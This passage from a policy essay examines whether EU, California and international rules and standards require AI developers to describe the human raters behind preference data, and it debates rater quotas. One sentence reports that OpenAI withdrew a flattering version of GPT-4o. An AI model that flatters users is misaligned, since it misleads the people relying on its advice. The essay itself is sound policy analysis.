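The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires a developer's technical documentation to include how the developer obtained and selected its data, the data's "scope and main characteristics", and methods for detecting bias, where applicable. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also describe adaptations such as "alignment and fine-tuning". These requirements can cover preference data, but the annex does not mention the people who produced it.

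Many developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form's example of a training process includes a stage using "a dataset of human preferences". Developers must give the "methods and resources used to annotate data" in a field that also covers how they obtained and selected the rest of their data. The recommended length for the whole field is 300 words. A developer could describe its raters there or write only that it had hired professional vendors.

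The developer doesn't have to publish the form. The AI Office and national authorities can see it only on request. Companies that build products on the model receive some parts automatically, but not the part about annotation. The maker of a hiring assistant could therefore document its own recruiters' choices in detail and know nothing about the raters who shaped the underlying model. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argues for making such documentation public and naming the organizations that do the annotation.

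The public does get a summary of training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) puts "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" in a final section for other sources, where a "narrative description" is enough. By contrast, developers that use AI feedback must name the general-purpose models that generated it, if those models are on the market. Developers must also describe the demographic characteristics of the content they scrape from websites. They do not have to say which country their human raters lived in.

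The template's purpose may explain the omission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* emphasizes that the summary will help copyright holders find out what content a developer used and whether the developer respected their rights. Copyright holders have little reason to care who compared answers to produce preference data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates the result. OpenAI names three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data. It also writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of "experienced professionals" who created data representing knowledge work. It does not give the number, countries or professions of the people who created data, or state whether any of them compared answers. OpenAI confirms that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT, but does not state whether that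 includes clicks on the approval buttons.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gave OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, though the grades cover the whole document, not just the lines about people. The group has found 80 summaries and identified 46 more models that seem to need one. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in March 2026. All three have now done so for at least some models, probably in part because enforcement was approaching. The AI Office is investigating compliance and intends to revise the template over time, so it could add a question about raters without new legislation.

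California has required a public summary of training data since January 2026. The summary must describe the types of labels in a dataset but need not describe the people who applied them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

### Standards on data quality and bias

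The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows a harmonized standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they had completed only one, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission has not requested any for general-purpose models.

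Two of the unfinished standards, prEN 18284 on dataset quality and prEN 18283 on bias, are relevant to raters. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, showed both still in development in July. Davenport (2025), convenor of the responsible working group, outlined the drafts in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Each had parts on reducing bias in annotations as well as in raw data, so the committee treats labellers' judgements as a possible source of bias.

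The dataset draft would define how to measure representativeness, according to a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute (*Artificial Intelligence*). DIN's notice for the bias draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This suggests that a developer's own specification would often determine what counts as bias. If a company specified a gentle chatbot, its gentleness might not count as bias however many users disliked it.

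The international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is published, and companies can follow it voluntarily. Part 4 covers the "labelling of data used for training ML systems" described in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024), which includes the labels that reward models learn from. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", according to CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024). The series can help a company show that it manages labelling in an orderly way, but neither part's scope includes a rule about whose judgement the labels should record.

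A lesser-known ISO series deals more directly with raters. *Language resource management — Corpus annotation project management — Part 1* (2025) covers how to run projects in which people label collections of text. A draft abstract, in iTeh's *Language resource management — Corpus Annotation Project Management — Part 1*, gives the aim as "error-free corpus annotation" and includes recommendations on team members' qualifications. A second part, on training workers, is in draft. A third, described in ISO's *Language resource management — Corpus annotation project management — Part 3*, would add continuous monitoring of annotators and checks on labels produced by language models.

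This approach suits labels such as parts of speech, where an expert can usually identify a mistake. On questions of tact, it would tend to make raters agree with whoever trained them. The series treats raters as workers who need to be competent and doesn't consider their age, country or politics.

IEEE 7003, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering association IEEE, came out in January 2025. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a running record of the groups a system affects, the risks to them and the decisions made about those risks. They also assess whether the data represents those groups. The standard is broad enough to cover preference data, but it focuses mainly on the people a system affects.

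In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that evaluations involving people be "representative of the relevant population". This covers people who take part in testing a model, but not those whose choices trained it, unless a developer chooses to treat both groups alike. A 2022 NIST report lists human judgement among the sources of bias in AI, but does not require anyone to describe raters. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which makes stricter federal guidance on rater pools unlikely for now.

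### Documents that do describe raters

Researchers have designed better forms for describing annotators than regulators have. In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman proposed data statements, short descriptions that accompany a language dataset. One section covers the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Data statements were meant to let later users judge whether results from one group of speakers and annotators would apply to another.

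CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, is a set of questions for developers that runs from task design to data release. The questions include whether the task is subjective, whose perspectives the developer sought or left out, what the platform paid, how the developer defined quality, and whether it analysed disagreement between groups. A developer that answered them would disclose its checks on raters as well as the raters' backgrounds. Disclosing the checks matters because a diverse pool can become uniform if the company removes everyone who disagrees with its staff.

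It is hard to tell how widely people use forms such as data statements and CrowdWorkSheets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reviewed academic papers, and Chalkidis reviewed developers' documents. Both found large gaps in what is known about raters, but neither counted how many datasets came with such a form.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover preference data? | Must developers describe the raters? |
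|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, applying from 2027 and 2028 | In high-risk systems | No explicit requirement |
| AI Act, technical documentation | In force | Yes | Not by name |
| AI Act, public summary | In force | Yes | No, a narrative about the data is enough |
| California training-data law | In force | Yes | No |
| European drafts on datasets and bias | Unfinished | Yes, as annotations | Final text not settled |
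| ISO/IEC 5259 | Published, voluntary | Yes, as labelled data | Not in the published scopes |
| ISO 24635 | Part 1 published, voluntary | Possibly, as annotated text | Their qualifications |
| IEEE 7003 | Published, voluntary | Broad enough to | Not its main concern |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | In general terms | Only people in evaluations |
| Data statements, CrowdWorkSheets | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |

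### Five things the earlier corrections had

Crash tests, growth charts and oximeters suggest what a more developed system might include.

| Feature | In the earlier cases | In preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data by group | Injuries by sex, oximeter errors by skin tone | Some research datasets, with no duty to collect it for released models |
| A body that owns the standard | WHO for growth charts, NHTSA for US crash dummies | Each developer, for its own models |
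| A written reference | Published growth standards, dummy designs and kidney equations | Published rules from some developers, but private rater pools |
| A test the product must pass | Crash tests, accuracy limits for oximeters | None for default behaviour |
| A route to revision | Expert reviews, public comments, new editions | Developers can revise at will, and sometimes consult the public |

Preference data has part of a written reference and a fast but private route to revision. It largely lacks the other three.

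The public mechanisms listed above are neither necessary nor sufficient to change a default. Kodak changed its film without any of them, because valuable customers complained about how it showed chocolate and furniture. Crash testing has had nearly all of them for decades, yet US regulations still use a small female dummy scaled down from a man. The mechanisms also serve different purposes. NHTSA's figures showed that women had more leg and foot injuries, which no individual driver could have established. A compulsory test then gives manufacturers a reason to act on such figures.

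Without outcome data by group, people who dislike a chatbot's default can describe their own experience but can't show how common it is, much like the parents who complained about school photographs in the 1950s. The lack of outcome data would also be the easiest gap to close. A developer could ask a few thousand people to compare its released model's answers with alternatives, then publish the results by country, age and language. PRISM showed that such a survey doesn't have to cost much.

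Finding an owner for the standard is harder. WHO could replace a growth chart for more than a hundred countries because their health services already looked to it for guidance. No organization has that standing on how chatbots give advice, and many people would object if one acquired it. A shared standard could also make rival models even more alike.

AI developers have a clear advantage in speed. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days, while NHTSA spent more than a decade on advanced dummies. But a company can also change a default that quickly without inviting comments or explaining whom it asked.

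### Where the comparison fails

An oximeter's reading can be checked against arterial blood, and a car's safety can be checked against the injuries people suffer in crashes. Some preference data can also be checked against facts. If raters prefer an answer with a dead web link or the wrong dose of a drug, the developer can show that they are mistaken. Flattery can be partly checked, because a developer could ask users a month later whether the advice had helped. When raters choose between a gentle and a blunt message, the developer may have only other opinions to check that choice against.

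This affects what a test could require. FDA's draft guidance limits how far an oximeter's average error may differ between skin-tone groups. Suppose a regulator set a similar limit for chatbots, and required that the share of people who agree with the default differ by no more than 10 points between groups. In the earlier example, group 1 makes up 70% of users and prefers the gentle answer 80% of the time, while group 2 prefers it 20% of the time. If the model gives the gentle answer with probability $p$, agreement is

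$$\text{group 1: } 0.2 + 0.6p \qquad \text{group 2: } 0.8 - 0.6p$$

A model that always gives the gentle answer satisfies group 1 in 80% of cases and group 2 in 20%, a difference of 60 points. To pass, it could give that answer at most about 58% of the time. At that rate, it would satisfy group 1 in 55% of cases and group 2 in 45%, and the average across all users would fall from 62% to 52%.

A better light source can make an oximeter more accurate for dark skin without making it less accurate for light skin, but with a single default on a matter of taste, improving one group's result often worsens another's. Results by group would still be worth publishing because they show which groups a default serves worse, but they can't determine how much worse is acceptable. A fixed limit would be a judgment on that question, even though it would look like only a measurement.

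The second difference, which helps the developer, is that a chatbot can answer each user differently, whereas a laboratory printing hundreds of rolls of film had one setting. The closest precedents are the Air Force's adjustable seats and the Philips camera with two skin-tone settings. A standard for chatbots could therefore cover how far users can adjust the answers, for example whether someone who wants blunt answers can get them, in any language, without knowing how to write a clever prompt.

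Adjusting a model to its users would make it harder to test, though. An inspector can crash a few copies of a car and reasonably assume that the rest are alike, but a model that adapts to its users has no single behaviour to inspect. The inspector would need to test it with many simulated or real users, and repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

### Should there be quotas for raters?

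None of these laws or standards sets demographic quotas for rater pools. A quota would be easy to write and audit, since an inspector would only have to count people. The objections to using quotas are serious, though some can be answered well.

Privacy requirements are the most immediate. European law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines how this protection conflicts with non-discrimination law, because a company may need the data to find out whether it treats groups differently. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, added by the Omnibus, permits the use of such data where it is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct certain biases and other data would not do. The article extends this permission to general-purpose models but "does not create any obligation"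 for their developers to look for bias.

The conditions would make a permanent quota system difficult. A company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It also must not let other parties access the data, but separate data firms now recruit many of the raters. Deletion would also prevent researchers from recombining the votes later, which jury learning requires. Davenport explained that the standards committee had not addressed an earlier version of these conditions, partly because nobody knew how to standardize a phrase like "strictly necessary".

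Much of the useful information, such as age, gender, country and language, is outside the specially protected categories, though ordinary privacy law still applies. Raters can volunteer the rest, as they did for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company can publish totals without individual records. Publishing totals works better for large pools. In a group of 40, a table showing one Muslim rater over 60 could identify that person to colleagues, so the company would have to merge or omit small categories. Contractors may also feel unable to refuse a question from the firm that pays them.

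Employment law is another obstacle, as OpenAI found when it hired contractors for InstructGPT. Developers can address this by recruiting in more countries and languages, weighting the judgements afterwards, or using paid survey participants instead of contractors.

A demographic quota costs more if it has to fill every combination of traits than if it only has to match the total for each trait. Three age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and two levels of education make 60 combinations. With ten people in each, a developer would need 600 raters, or 12,000 to repeat this in 20 countries. At PRISM's average payment of about £11 a person, that comes to roughly £130,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a university laboratory could not. Survey researchers usually avoid the problem by matching the total for each trait separately. Specialists are more expensive, but a demographic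 quota makes less sense for them because a question about contract law, for example, needs people who know the law.

The best-supported objection to quotas is that they treat groups as uniform. Ali and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that demographic traits poorly predict how a person will rate an answer or a prompt. A company could fill every quota with people who have similar tastes, then present the completed table as proof of fairness. Even a perfectly proportional pool gives a minority little protection, because training can turn an answer preferred by 62% of raters into one the model gives 99% of the time.

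Supporters of quotas can reply that small average differences still decide close votes, and that the differences may be larger on religion, dialect or national politics. They can also point out that a company can't tell whether a group differs if it recruits nobody from that group. This is a good argument for including enough people from each group to measure disagreement, but it doesn't require their numbers to match the census. A group that makes up 2% of the population would supply only 20 people in a proportional sample of 1,000, too few for a reliable result. A developer who wanted to know what the group thought would have to recruit far more of its members.
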